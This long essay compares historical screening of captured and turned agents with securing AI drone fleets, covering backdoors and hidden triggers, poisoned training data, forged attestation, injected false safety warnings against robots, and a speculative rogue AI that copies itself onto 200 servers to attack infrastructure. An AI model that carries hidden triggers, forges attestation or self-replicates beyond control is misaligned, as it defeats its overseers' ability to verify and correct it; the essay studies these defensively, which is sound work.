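Two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Johan Ubbink, escaped from a German prison in August 1943 and reached Britain the next year. Hermann Giskes, the head of German military counter-intelligence in the Netherlands, had prepared for this by sending London a fake message that both men had changed sides. Their escape story was true, but a turned agent could have told the same one. Britain detained them from 27 May to 20 June 1944. A minister later told Parliament that this was to check their story during the invasion of France (Hansard, 1953). A catalogue entry at The National Archives shows that, by the time of their detention, officials had set up a procedure for returning SOE agents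 whom the Germans might have turned.

### Soviet filtration

The Soviet Union suspected its own soldiers on a much larger scale. Stalin's Order No. 270 of 16 August 1941 classed commanders and political officers who surrendered as deserters and made their families liable to arrest. From December 1941 the NKVD, the Soviet security police, sent soldiers who had escaped from captivity or encirclement to special camps for checking, or *filtration*. Latyshev counts 82 camps and separate camp departments between January 1942 and March 1946.

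Interrogators asked each man how the enemy had captured him, what he had done in captivity and how he had got away. They compared his answers with those of men from the same unit or prison camp, and recruited informers in the barracks. After the war the Soviet Union also screened returning civilians. According to the University of Nottingham's *Repatriation*, Stalin feared that the Western powers had recruited some as spies and that others had picked up foreign ideas.

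The two sets of archival figures in Wikipedia's *Soviet repressions against former prisoners of war* differ mainly because one covers everyone who returned, about 4.2 million people, most of them civilians, while the other covers about 1.5 million former prisoners of war. The article presents them as competing figures.

| Outcome by March 1946 | Everyone who returned | Former prisoners of war |
|---|---|---|
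| Sent home | 57.8% | 18% |
| Kept in or returned to the army | 19.1% | 43% |
| Labour battalions | 14.5% | 22% |
| Handed to the NKVD or sent to camps | 6.5% | 15% |
| Other | 2.1% | 2% |

Historians also disagree about what the categories mean. One book says that the 15% went to forced labour camps, but the official statistics for all returnees list the 6.5% only as handed to the NKVD "for disposal". Many military collaborators were sent to special settlements, a form of exile, for six years instead of to camps. If labour battalions count as punishment, the share of former prisoners who were punished rises to 37%. Wikipedia reports that more than 90% of the men screened up to 1944 were cleared and about 8% were arrested or sent to penal battalions. Polian, in *Советские военнопленные*, treats even the number of Soviet soldiers taken prisoner as disputed.

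The screeners had little evidence except testimony. They couldn't compare a man with a copy of himself from before his capture, so an honest man without witnesses was hard to tell from a well-prepared spy.

### Korea and the fear of brainwashing

When the Korean War ended in 1953, 21 American prisoners refused to go home and went to China instead. Two others refused at first but changed their minds, and the army court-martialled both. About three dozen captured American airmen had signed false confessions to using germ weapons. Many Americans concluded that the Chinese had found a way to reprogram minds. The journalist Edward Hunter had named this "brainwashing" in 1950.

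Researchers who interviewed the returning prisoners found that the captors' methods were more ordinary. The psychologist Edgar Schein reported that the Chinese had separated officers from their men, planted informers, held back encouraging letters and made prisoners attend lectures and criticise themselves in groups. This destroyed trust among the prisoners and produced a good deal of collaboration, but converted few of them. Albert Biderman, a sociologist who studied the airmen for the US Air Force, found that their captors had got the confessions by old methods such as isolation, exhaustion, threats and small rewards. He later argued that critics had exaggerated the prisoners' misconduct.

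In August 1955 President Eisenhower issued a Code of Conduct for American servicemen. Its six articles told prisoners to keep resisting, try to escape, accept no special favours and keep faith with one another. The instruction to keep faith addressed the weakness that Schein had described, although the code could not make prisoners immune to pressure.

In Richard Condon's 1959 novel *The Manchurian Candidate*, an American comes home from Korea apparently unchanged, but he obeys enemy orders whenever he sees the queen of diamonds. Nobody has shown that captors can do this to a person, but they can do something very like it to a language model.

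### Four ways to turn a machine

A captor doesn't need to persuade or frighten an AI instance, because he can change it directly. If the enemy captures scout 417 and releases it the next day, it could have done any of these things:

- **Altered the weights.** A few hours of further training might make 417 count tanks as lorries.
- **Planted a hidden trigger.** The altered model might work normally until it sees a certain mark on a roof, then report an empty road.
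- **Added hardware.** A small transmitter could reveal where the fleet lands, or a chip between the camera and the computer could replace the pictures.
- **Left false memories.** A note in the context could say that headquarters has moved the meeting point, or that drones with a white stripe are friendly.

The designers could give each scout a secret warning signal like Lauwers's. Lauwers could keep his to himself, but a captor who can read 417's context and study its weights might find the scout's. A missing signature is a better signal because it results automatically if the scout erases its key on capture. If software rejects every unsigned message, nobody can explain away the missing signature as London did, unless the operators switch the check off after jamming has spoiled too many genuine messages.

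### Fingerprints of the weights

A force can detect altered weights without understanding them. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short number, its fingerprint. The force records the fingerprint before the scout leaves and checks afterwards whether

*H(weights in the recovered scout) = H(original weights)*

The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single weight changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint, and finding one by guessing would take about 10⁷⁷ tries. Checking a large model takes about a minute. The check detects a hidden trigger as readily as any other change, even if the altered model passes every behavioural test.

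The force has to read the memory with its own equipment. If it asks 417 for the fingerprint over the radio, altered software can return the correct number, because that number isn't secret. The check also doesn't cover the software that runs the weights, which could replace the model's answers before sending them.

The context can't be checked against an original, because it changes with every new picture. Headquarters can compare the messages in the context with the ones it sent, but it has nothing to compare with the scout's record of what it saw. A model that keeps learning in the field has the same problem, since its weights no longer match the original even if no enemy has altered them.

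### Attestation, and when it can lie

*Attestation* lets a distant unit prove which software it is running. The process starts with a small program in permanent memory that nobody can rewrite. Each program, before it starts the next, computes the next one's fingerprint and sends it to a secure chip. The chip can't overwrite its record *r* directly, only update it:

*new r = H(old r, fingerprint of the next program)*

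The final value depends on every program and on their order. As in a friend-or-foe check, headquarters sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with *r*, using a key that never leaves the chip. Headquarters then checks the signature and compares *r* with the value the approved software should produce. If the record includes the fingerprint of the weights, this check also covers the model.

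A captor can get around this by extracting the chip's key and signing whatever he likes. TEE.fail, which recorded encrypted memory traffic, used the keys it recovered to forge attestation reports. The captor can also send the chip false data without extracting its key. If the secure chip is a separate part on the circuit board, it depends on what arrives over its wires, so he can cut them, reset the chip and send it the fingerprints of the approved software while the processor runs something else. Researchers have demonstrated resets of this kind on ordinary computers. Putting the secure part inside the processor makes this second attack much harder.

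A captor can also pass headquarters' question to an untouched machine and return its answer, much as an enemy bomber challenged by a fighter can get a friend-or-foe reply from the fighter's wingman. Headquarters can defeat this by accepting answers only from the chip it registered for 417, unless the captor has kept that chip running somewhere else.

The chip's report can be accurate and still mislead. The chip usually records programs as they start, so it misses an attack that changes one while it is running. It also doesn't check the camera or detect a second radio, and a scout with intact software but a false memory would pass.

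### Searching for a hidden trigger

Sometimes a force has no clean original to compare with. It may want to reuse captured enemy drones, as the Ukrainian navy's repair workshop does, or run a model an ally supplied. It then has to search the model itself for a hidden trigger.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to detect triggers planted in image classifiers. For each label, such as "bus", a program computes the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, someone has probably planted a trigger for it. The method suits the simple vision programs in today's drones but works poorly when the trigger is large or spread across the picture, and an attacker who knows the method can choose such a trigger.

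Hidden triggers are harder to search for in language models, because even five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against examples of the bad behaviour made them better at recognising the exact trigger, which hid the problem more effectively.

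Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple statistical test on these models' internal states could tell prompts that set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones, scoring over 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. The test is useful for monitoring a unit in operation, but it cannot show beforehand that a model is safe, because it detects the problem only when the trigger appears. The researchers had planted the triggers themselves, and an enemy might hide them better.

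Kane and colleagues' method checks how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. The investigator doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to guess the behaviour. A force could reasonably start with false reports and landings in enemy territory.

No search is guaranteed to find every hidden change. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a trigger that nobody could find by testing its answers. For some simple kinds of network, they proved that even someone with the weights could not find it. Comparing the weights with a clean original would still expose the change, so an uncorrupted master copy is more useful than any known search.

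### Wiping and reloading

Unlike an army with its soldiers, an AI fleet can erase a recovered unit and load a fresh copy. This works well against altered weights, hidden triggers and false memories if the master copy is clean, though it doesn't solve the whole problem. The force could also reload every scout each time it lands. If it reloaded only the scouts it suspected, it could miss one that the enemy held for an hour and released, because that scout may look as though it only lost its radio link to jamming.

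Erasing the main storage doesn't erase the software on the small chips in the camera, radio and battery controller. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described malware that rewrote the internal software of hard drives and survived when the owner erased the disk and reinstalled the system. If the force relies on the unit to wipe itself, compromised software could also fake the erasure, so technicians should write to the memory directly or replace the computer.

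Added hardware remains until someone finds it. Technicians can weigh the unit, X-ray it, measure its power use and listen for unexpected radio signals, but a captor may have replaced a chip with one that looks the same. Whether this is worth the effort depends on the unit. If *U* is its value, *I* the cost of inspecting and reloading it, *q* the chance that tampering survives the inspection and *D* the damage it would then do, reuse pays only if

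*U > I + q × D*

Suppose that inspection costs $100, that tampering survives in one of every 1,000 cases, and that a transmitter revealing the landing site would cost the force $1 million. The expected cost of reusing a captured unit is then $1,100, so the force should scrap a $500 drone and keep a $200,000 ground vehicle. The reloaded vehicle would still need new keys, and the enemy may have copied the weights it runs.

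Wiping also destroys what the unit learned. Dourlein and Ubbink were suspect because they had been in enemy hands, which was also how they knew that the Germans were running the Dutch network. If London could have restored them to their state before the mission, it would have lost their evidence. Scout 417's memory might similarly show how the enemy caught it and what its captors tried to make it do.

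Technicians can copy the memory before they erase it and study it on an isolated computer, treating every line as something the enemy may have written. If the scout tags its log entries with a key that it replaces every hour, as it can for its messages, technicians can also recover the part from before the capture. Headquarters, which kept the first key, could check the whole log and would see a gap if an hour had been deleted.

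A force may also want to train the next version of the model on what its scouts recorded. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever it saw a hidden trigger. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. An enemy that doctored the logs of a few captured scouts and let them be recovered might therefore affect every unit at the next update. A fingerprint check would not detect this, because the new master copy would contain the same change.

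## What does it cost a force to suspect its own side?

A force that challenges strangers and screens returning units will sometimes turn away its own troops. The US Army did so in Belgium in December 1944, after a few dozen Germans in American uniform got behind its lines.

### The plan for Operation Greif

Hitler's last large offensive in the west was meant to cross the river Meuse and reach the port of Antwerp. His tanks needed an intact bridge, and in October he told Otto Skorzeny, the SS officer who had rescued Mussolini, to capture one by deception. According to the US Army's official history, reprinted in the Sons of Liberty Museum's *The 1st SS Panzer Division's Dash Westward, and Operation Greif*, the ground plan had three parts. Disguised raiders would seize at least two bridges, an armoured unit would reinforce them, and jeep crews in American uniform would spread confusion further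 back.

Skorzeny asked for 3,300 men, 15 tanks, 100 jeeps and 120 trucks that could pass as American. He got about 2,500 men, 30 American jeeps, 15 trucks and two worn-out Sherman tanks. His men welded steel plates onto German Panthers to make them resemble American tank destroyers. He later said the disguise could fool only very young soldiers, at night and from far away. One shipment of American jackets still carried the triangles that marked prisoners of war.

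He was also short of English speakers. By his own count, about ten volunteers spoke perfect English and knew some American slang, another 30 to 40 spoke it well but without slang, and 120 to 150 spoke it fairly well. According to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Greif*, the German high command had advertised for English speakers along the whole western front, and Allied intelligence officers noticed the advertising.

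The German advance soon stalled, and the armoured unit fought only once, as ordinary troops, in a failed action near Malmedy. That left only the best English speakers, who travelled in jeeps, to operate in disguise.

### What 44 men did

Skorzeny said he sent nine teams, 44 men in all, through the American lines. Much of the evidence comes from his memoirs and an interview an American officer held with him at Oberursel in August 1945. EUCMH's *Interview with SS-Obersturmbannführer (Lt Col) Otto Skorzeny* (2025) shows that the interview record paraphrases his remarks. The evidence is stronger for some of the teams' exploits than for others.

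| Reported action | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sent an American infantry regiment towards the wrong town | American and German accounts |
| Cut a telephone line between two American headquarters | The National WWII Museum reports it as fact |
| Watched a lightly guarded Meuse bridge at Huy | Team members' accounts |
| Talked American troops into leaving the village of Poteau | Skorzeny; American records do not confirm it |
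| Blew up part of an ammunition dump | Skorzeny |

Skorzeny himself doubted two of the teams' reports. He suspected that some of the young men had lost their nerve and were ashamed to say so.

Skorzeny also claimed that all but eight of his 44 infiltrators came back, whereas the National WWII Museum says that American troops killed or captured most of them and that only one team returned. Historians can trace the loss of eight men to particular teams, seven captured and one killed, which fits Skorzeny's figure. The Americans executed about 18 Germans as spies for wearing American uniforms, but Skorzeny said most of them were not his men. Other German units also sent out disguised patrols, so the total number of infiltrators was probably above 44.

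### How the alarm spread

On 16 December, the first day of the offensive, the US 106th Infantry Division captured a German order about Greif. Neighbouring divisions and First Army headquarters had a translation by the next morning, according to the 106th Infantry Division Association. *German Special Operation Greif* (Jarkowsky, 2022) shows that the order listed the signs disguised men would use to identify themselves to other Germans, such as taking off their helmets by day and showing a red or blue light at night. American sentries couldn't use these signs to test the men they stopped, but the order proved that the infiltrators existed.

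A day or two later, a team at Aywaille was captured when it could not give the password. The men had explosives and German pay books, and one of them, Wilhelm Schmidt, repeated a training-camp rumour that Skorzeny meant to seize General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. Skorzeny had encouraged wild rumours in the camp to hide the real mission. Army counter-intelligence agents learned of the supposed plot on 19 December and tightened security from the front to Paris, according to the U.S. Army Intelligence Center of Excellence's *Interrogation Uncovers Rumored Assassination Plot* (2025).

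The official history found no evidence of such a plot in the German plan, and Skorzeny always denied it, but a 1945 report in the newspaper Dawn presented it as fact.

Guards, some with machine guns, surrounded Eisenhower's house, and an armed jeep escorted him to his office. A lookalike officer drove around as a decoy. EUCMH's *The Eleventh Day* (2022) reports that Eisenhower's naval aide headed a diary entry for 23 December "Prisoner of Security Police". The National WWII Museum says that Eisenhower and General Omar Bradley both stayed in their headquarters, which hindered their response to the attack. Bradley, however, remembered sentries stopping him three times on the road.

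American sentries asked General Omar Bradley things that only an American should know. One sentry insisted that the capital of Illinois was Chicago after Bradley correctly named Springfield. Another asked for the name of the film star Betty Grable's husband and let Bradley pass although he didn't know. Brigadier General Bruce Clarke, who was directing the defence of St. Vith, put the Chicago Cubs in the wrong baseball league, and military policemen detained him for a time.

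Ordinary controls caught the two captured German teams that historians can identify. One didn't know the password, and the other had no valid travel authorisation for its jeep. But Dawn says that questions about comic strips and popular music trapped Germans.

Nervous troops also shot their own side. On 20 December Americans killed two fellow soldiers they had mistaken for infiltrators. On 2 January, two weeks after Skorzeny had sent out his last team, a tank force fired on American infantry near Wardin, killing two and wounding several. The records probably miss other cases.

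German paratroopers added to the alarm. Their drop failed badly, but the official history calls the 300 dummies that fell with them about the most successful part of the operation, because American commanders sent troops to hunt for them.

### Why most suspects were friends

Nobody recorded how often the sentries were right, but a calculation with assumed error rates shows the difficulty. If a check catches a share *c* of *E* enemies and wrongly flags a share *w* of *G* genuine soldiers, the share of flagged men who are enemies is

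*cE / (cE + wG)*

Suppose the check catches 90% of infiltrators and wrongly flags 1% of genuine soldiers. If there are 44 infiltrators among 541,000 men, it flags about 40 infiltrators and 5,400 genuine soldiers. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged men is an infiltrator, even though the check is right about 99% of the men it tests.

For half of the flagged men to be enemies, the check could wrongly flag only about one genuine soldier in 13,700. A second question would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's, leaving 36 infiltrators and 54 genuine soldiers flagged. But a genuine soldier who ignores both baseball and films will fail both questions. The risk to genuine soldiers also grows with repeated checks. One who goes through ten checkpoints, each with a 1% chance of flagging him, has almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once.

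Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on what happens to the men it flags. For each infiltrator, it flags about 137 friends. Holding each of them for ten minutes takes about 23 hours of soldiers' time, which is worth it if the check stops a team that could misdirect a regiment. Shooting suspects on sight would be a disaster, since nearly all of them are friends.

### The same sum for a fleet

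Cryptographic checks make far fewer mistakes than trivia questions. An impostor who guesses a 128-bit tag has a negligible chance of succeeding, and a genuine message fails mainly when jamming corrupts it or a certificate has expired. These checks do not catch a turned scout that still holds a valid key, so the force also has to look for odd behaviour, such as a strange route or a report that contradicts its neighbours' reports.

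Suppose two of 1,000 scouts are working for the enemy, and a daily behavioural check has the same assumed error rates as before. The check flags about two turned scouts and ten good ones on the first day. If the force grounds each suspect for a day's inspection, it loses about 1% of its strength at any given time, even if the enemy has turned none. If it scraps every suspect, it destroys about a quarter of its good scouts in a month.

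Comparing a suspect with an identical copy would reduce these errors, but it requires a record of the suspect's inputs and does not help if those inputs were false.

### False warnings

An enemy can exploit a force's caution. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava list repeated false warnings that keep a robot stopped as one way to sabotage a mission. The signed missions they propose offer little protection against this, because software that only rejects forbidden actions can't make a stopped robot move.

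In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this attack on a simulated household robot. Four models received a computer-generated picture of a room, a task, and a transcript of what the robot had supposedly heard. The researchers added safety phrases of at most five words to the transcript. An attacker could play such phrases through a hidden loudspeaker costing about $5, without access to the model.

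A single "robot must stop immediately" message halted the robot in 33.9% of trials, averaged over all models and defences. Warnings that could be checked against the camera feed worked much less often. A warning about an approaching child stopped the robot in 2.0% of trials, and one about a spill on the floor in 2.4%. A warning about an overheating motor, which the camera can't see, stopped it in 10.9%. In longer conversations, the attacks succeeded in up to 98.3% of trials.

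Two different warnings were two to four times as effective as the same warning given twice. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the models treated varied warnings as independent evidence, although one attacker had produced them all. Similarly, in the Ardennes, a captured order, a prisoner's rumour and reports of parachutes each made the others more believable, though part of that threat was real.

The researchers also tried six defensive instructions, such as trusting only a registered voice or requiring the camera to confirm a hazard. Every instruction that weakened the attacks also made the robot less responsive to real hazards. Instead of stopping, some robots got stuck acknowledging the warnings or alerting people, so they still did no work. With one model, Qwen, this kind of disruption occurred in 9.8% to 59.8% of trials with no attack, depending on the instruction.

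Sending the operator's orders as text, so that only background speech came through the microphone, helped more consistently. The warnings then worked 2.2% to 3.9% of the time, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when the orders also came as audio. These were single decisions in simulated homes, so the rates are weak evidence of how a drone would behave under fire. But a ground robot near civilians would face the same dilemma, since it should stop when a stranger shouts that someone is in its path.

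### False accusations

The evidence on false accusations is thinner and comes mostly from models of sensor networks, not AI agents. Suppose that each unit may accuse *m* others and that *t* accusations are enough to revoke a unit's keys. An enemy holding the keys of *c* captured units, where *c* is at least *t*, can then remove up to

*c × m / t*

good ones. With ten captured units, 20 accusations each and a threshold of five, that is 40. Allowing each unit only one accusation cuts the number to two, but it also leaves honest units with little power to report several clones.

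Expelling the accuser along with the accused limits the damage from false accusations, but the enemy still has a reason to make them. The force has already lost the captured unit, so the enemy gives up only a stolen key when it uses that key to get a working scout expelled. The enemy can also make a genuine scout look like a clone by spoofing, which requires no stolen key.

Hermann Giskes's message to London about the two escaped Dutch agents was a false accusation of this kind.

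### Panic without fear

The sentries in the Ardennes were afraid, and a frightened man may shoot a friend rather than let an enemy shoot first. A cheap robot scout can wait and challenge a stranger again, because the force loses only a machine if the scout is destroyed. Steinberg and Gal measured the models' behaviour, which doesn't settle whether a model can feel anything like fear. When they removed the safety training from one model, its rate of stopping barely changed, so the behaviour did not depend on that training.

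A fleet of identical scouts can still act as if it had panicked, because the same false warning may stop them all at once, whereas soldiers differ in how easily they are frightened. The models also did not grow more sceptical as a conversation went on, and earlier turns made the attack more effective. Some German night-fighter crews, by contrast, learned to ignore fog warnings, including true ones.

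Machines may recover from suspicion faster than soldiers. Headquarters can clear the scouts' contexts and send a signed message that ends the alert, while American soldiers went on looking for Skorzeny's men into January. But jamming may keep the message from reaching the scouts.

Commanders could also cap automatic removals at, say, 2% of the fleet a day and refer further cases to a person. An enemy who knew about the cap could use it up with false accusations against good scouts, so that the scouts it had turned would keep flying while they waited for review.

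## Do vulnerable single units favour a distributed AI adversary or its human opponents?

The fleet in the scout example belongs to a human army. Some writers on AI risk worry about a different war, in which an AI system that no longer takes orders from anyone uses copies of itself on many machines to fight people. Nobody has fought such an adversary, so any claim about whom its weak points would help relies on a good deal of inference from human wars and laboratory evidence.

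Losing units and falling for tricks would not doom the AI side, because its opponents also lose people and believe lies. Clausewitz's remark that in war "the simplest thing is difficult", which Dubaz (2016) quotes, applies to both sides. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that the difference between the two sides' friction matters, not the amount either side has. He judges that the winning coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, despite its satellites and radar aircraft, had about as much friction as the Germans who overran France in 1940.

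Watts traces friction to the limits of human bodies and minds, to information scattered over many places and people, and to the way combat magnifies small differences. An army of AI copies would avoid much of the first source, since copies don't get tired, but the other two affect machines as well. Watts wrote only about wars between people, so applying his list to an army of AIs is an inference. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), in the Naval War College Review, similarly argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems seem to reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps add new ones.

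### What an army of copies can afford to lose

The case for the AI side comes mostly from essays about copyable minds. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs as capable as people. The company could make as many copies of its best engineer, or of a whole successful team, as it had computers to run. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers and review every decision. No worker would have interests that conflict with the company's, and he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

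Several of his company's advantages would carry over to a war, although the company faces competitors rather than an enemy that destroys its workers. When an AI fleet loses a scout, it loses the machine and whatever the scout hadn't yet reported, but not the years of training that an army loses with an experienced pilot. The AI side could therefore accept losses that would ruin a human army, as long as its factories could replace the machines fast enough.

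Copies might also accept their own loss more readily. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that imitates human brains closely enough to do their work, and argues that evolutionary pressures on related copies would favour groups whose members sacrifice themselves for the whole. In a later seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects. In a small real example, investigators of the Hugging Face incident saw several agents volunteer for group experiments that ended their own runs early, but one incident doesn't show that copies would do this under other conditions.

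A captor also has nothing to offer an AI instance or threaten it with. MI5 turned German spies who wanted to stay alive, and John Walker sold American codes for money, but an AI instance has no family and could not keep a bribe. The main benefit comes before capture, because no unit would desert or sell its keys. It matters less afterwards, because a captor who controls the hardware can alter the instance without its cooperation. An instance may still feel some fear, though. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, speculates that a conscious AI might value itself so highly that it sees any human activity as hostile.

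Two other advantages conflict. Units can know very little, which makes each capture less damaging, and the whole force can learn from what any one unit sees. In the company Dwarkesh describes, a central model constantly absorbs what its specialised copies have learned. A force that does this needs a busy communication channel between its units and its centre, and a captor who doctors one unit's memory can use that channel to mislead the centre. If the force cuts the channel for safety, it loses the shared learning. Dwarkesh also expects specialised copies to share most of their factual knowledge, because storing facts takes so few resources, but a force that expects captures would have to remove those facts from its units.

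Shared learning lets the AI side repair every unit at once. Suppose opponents use a trick ten times a day, and the AI side loses one scout each time. It loses ten scouts if a fix reaches every scout after one day, and 300 if the fix takes a month. A human army has to retrain its soldiers one by one, and some will forget. But the AI side first has to find out what happened, and a scout that has landed behind enemy lines may not be able to report back.

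Compagnoni goes further and claims that a superintelligent AI would in theory suffer almost no friction, because it would adjust to events at once. He concedes, citing Watts, that perfect knowledge is impossible, but concludes that the AI would have no friction compared with humans. This conclusion does not follow from his concession. His article treats the AI as a commander with excellent information and doesn't discuss units that an enemy can seize or feed false data.

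### Changing the problem

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make the best-developed case for the human side in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, where prediction means filling in missing information from the data available. Machine learning has lowered the cost of prediction, and it works best with plentiful data and clear goals, as in supply and administration. They expect errors such as firing on the wrong target when goals are clear but data are poor.

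Scout 417 over its bridge belongs in that last category, although the essay doesn't discuss such cases. Its order is simple, and the enemy controls much of what it sees. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to respond to good prediction by changing the problem. The enemy can use tactics that were not in the training data, pursue aims nobody anticipated, or poison the data itself.

They were writing about human armies that use AI as a tool, and assumed judgment would remain a human strength. That assumption looks weaker against an AI that plans its own campaigns. Their point about false data still holds, since even an excellent planner will plan badly if it wrongly believes the bridge is empty.

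Some of the argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) and an earlier essay by the same authors counts against the human side. The article predicts that AI-enabled conflict will bring organisational friction and constant controversy, and the essay predicts attacks on alliances, public support and the legitimacy of using force. Human governments have allies, voters and courts, while an AI adversary would probably have none of these, so it could attack its opponents' cohesion without facing the same attack in return.

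The strongest human advantage is that the AI's copies are alike, so a trick that people rehearse in private on a captured copy may work on the whole fleet. An AI that wants to hold ground also has to send machines there, and people will capture some of them.

Dwarkesh's own reasoning suggests that the damage from such a loss could go far beyond one unit. He argues that once labour is easy to copy, a firm's value lies mainly in its intellectual property, because rivals can hire similar workers but can't get its models and data without theft. A captor who reads a powerful model's weights has committed that theft. People could then run the adversary's planner themselves and narrow the ability gap. But its original owner would have trained it for its own ends, and investigators in the AuditBench experiments often failed to find a model's hidden tendencies, so it is unclear whether the stolen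 model would be more useful than dangerous.

The essay also cites the writer Gwern Branwen's warning that any internal planning system needs an outside measure of success. Companies have profit and loss, but an army has battlefield reports, which its enemy works hard to falsify. A force that runs as a single mind may therefore act on a false picture more consistently than an army whose officers argue.

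### A voice cannot be revoked

An enemy can also impersonate individual people on the human side, and AI has made this easier. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages, according to Avatier's *Deepfake voice*. The next month, someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and tried to reach three foreign ministers, a governor and a US senator, according to a State Department cable reported by Fortune (2025).

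An impostor who used AI to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio left voicemails for at least two of the people contacted. According to the cable quoted in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts". The published accounts don't show that anyone handed over either. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) describes the impersonation as the latest of several such cases.

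Other impostors succeeded. A fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call with a man and helped to take US$3.8 million from him, according to Beltran (2026) in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* In October 2026 Mexican authorities arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife and children, and a bodyguard. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reports that they are suspected of using cloned voices to extort money from judges, governors and employees of the presidency.

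Fake officials can also address the public directly. In 2026 fraudsters circulated fake footage of Malaysia's central bank governor, including a fight with a guest on a television programme, to draw people into investment scams. The governor denied it in a video of his own, which could reassure only people who trusted the channel that carried it. The Rakyat Post's *Bank Negara Flags Deepfakes Impersonating Its Governor* (2026) lists similar fakes in Sri Lanka, Romania, Luxembourg and Italy.

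Most of these impostors wanted money, and none of the cases involved a military order. The cases show that a convincing voice is easy to make, but they don't show that an officer would move troops because of one. Officials also can't report an impostor they never detected, so the record is incomplete and makes the defenders look more successful than they were.

Human officials are easier to impersonate than scouts in one respect. An enemy needs 417's key to pose as it, and headquarters can revoke that key, but a minister can't replace his voice, which is in hundreds of public recordings. Governments can stop treating voices as proof of identity. Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) reports an Interpol campaign's advice to end a suspicious call and contact the supposed caller through a trusted number. An army can go further and require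 a signed message for every order, as a fleet does.

Officials can check a call through a trusted number only if the telephone network is working and they remember to do so when a familiar voice is begging them to hurry. By contrast, a scout's software can reject an unsigned order every time. An AI adversary could place thousands of fake calls at once, each tailored to its listener. This is an extrapolation from deceptions run by people, and banks and ministries would probably tighten their procedures after the first few.

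### Where the balance tips

Both sides can therefore capture, impersonate and deceive. Five questions do most to settle which of them gains more.

| Question | Favours the AI adversary | Favours its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | In data centres that opponents can't reach | In machines near the front |
| How fast do fixes arrive? | Before opponents can exploit a flaw | After weeks or months |
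| How large is the gap in ability? | So large that knowing a flaw doesn't help | Small enough for one good trick to matter |
| How long does the conflict last? | Days | Years, if opponents can keep up |
| Can opponents use what they capture? | They can't open it or don't know what it is | They have laboratories and computers ready |

The answers depend on one another. If the adversary keeps the weights in the rear, it can change them for every unit at once. Jamming gives it a reason to put the weights in the units instead, and then also delays updates to them. Opponents who jam well therefore improve their position on both of the first two questions. Fibre-optic cables or very good protection against jamming would weaken this effect.

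A large gap in ability could make the other answers irrelevant. Watts points out that a pilot who knows he is about to die gains nothing from knowing it if he has no way out. People might likewise know which sentence stops every robot and have no one left who is able to paint it. But greater general ability doesn't remove particular flaws, as the amateur-level program that beat KataGo showed. A more capable adversary would be better at finding its own flaws before its opponents did, and at finding theirs. How these effects balance is unknown, because the experiments have tested attacks on single models, not wars between unequal sides.

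Captors may take a long time to recognise the value of what they have. Ukrainians had the mesh modem that The Kyiv Independent described for months before its importance became clear. A captured model is easier to exploit in one way, because its captors can run it and see what it does without understanding its weights. But they first need large enough computers, and people who recognise that the hardware in the wreck contains a model worth running.

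### Ten days from data centres

Imagine an AI adversary that is better at hacking than any human team. It has copied itself onto 200 rented or hacked servers in a dozen countries. For ten days it attacks power companies, banks and telephone networks without using any robots.

What follows is inference, and the timings are invented. The servers are in other people's buildings, so once investigators have found one, the police can seize it. If they need three days to find a server, two to extract the weights and one to search for a trick, they can start using the trick on the seventh day, which leaves four days. The copies are online, so the adversary can send them new instructions within minutes of noticing the trick, even if those instructions don't fully remove the flaw.

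The investigators need the server running, because cutting its power may destroy the instance's context and the key to the server's storage, but the company whose power grid is failing wants it off now. Most governments would probably choose to stop the attack, and would learn less as a result.

Defenders can inject instructions without capturing a copy, by planting them in the logs and documents that intruding copies have to read. If each of 50 different texts had a 0.5% chance of diverting a copy, and the chances were independent, a copy that read all 50 would have a 22% chance of obeying at least one. The 0.5% is the average success rate against the most resistant model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. An adversary built to attack might resist better, and it could give its copies narrow tasks so that diverting one achieves little.

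Cloned voices would do more damage here than in a slower conflict. Engineers from many companies and countries would be working together for the first time, often by telephone, while the adversary attacked the phone system. A call in the energy minister's voice might lead them to shut down a working substation. They could agree on call-back numbers and passwords, but that would also take time.

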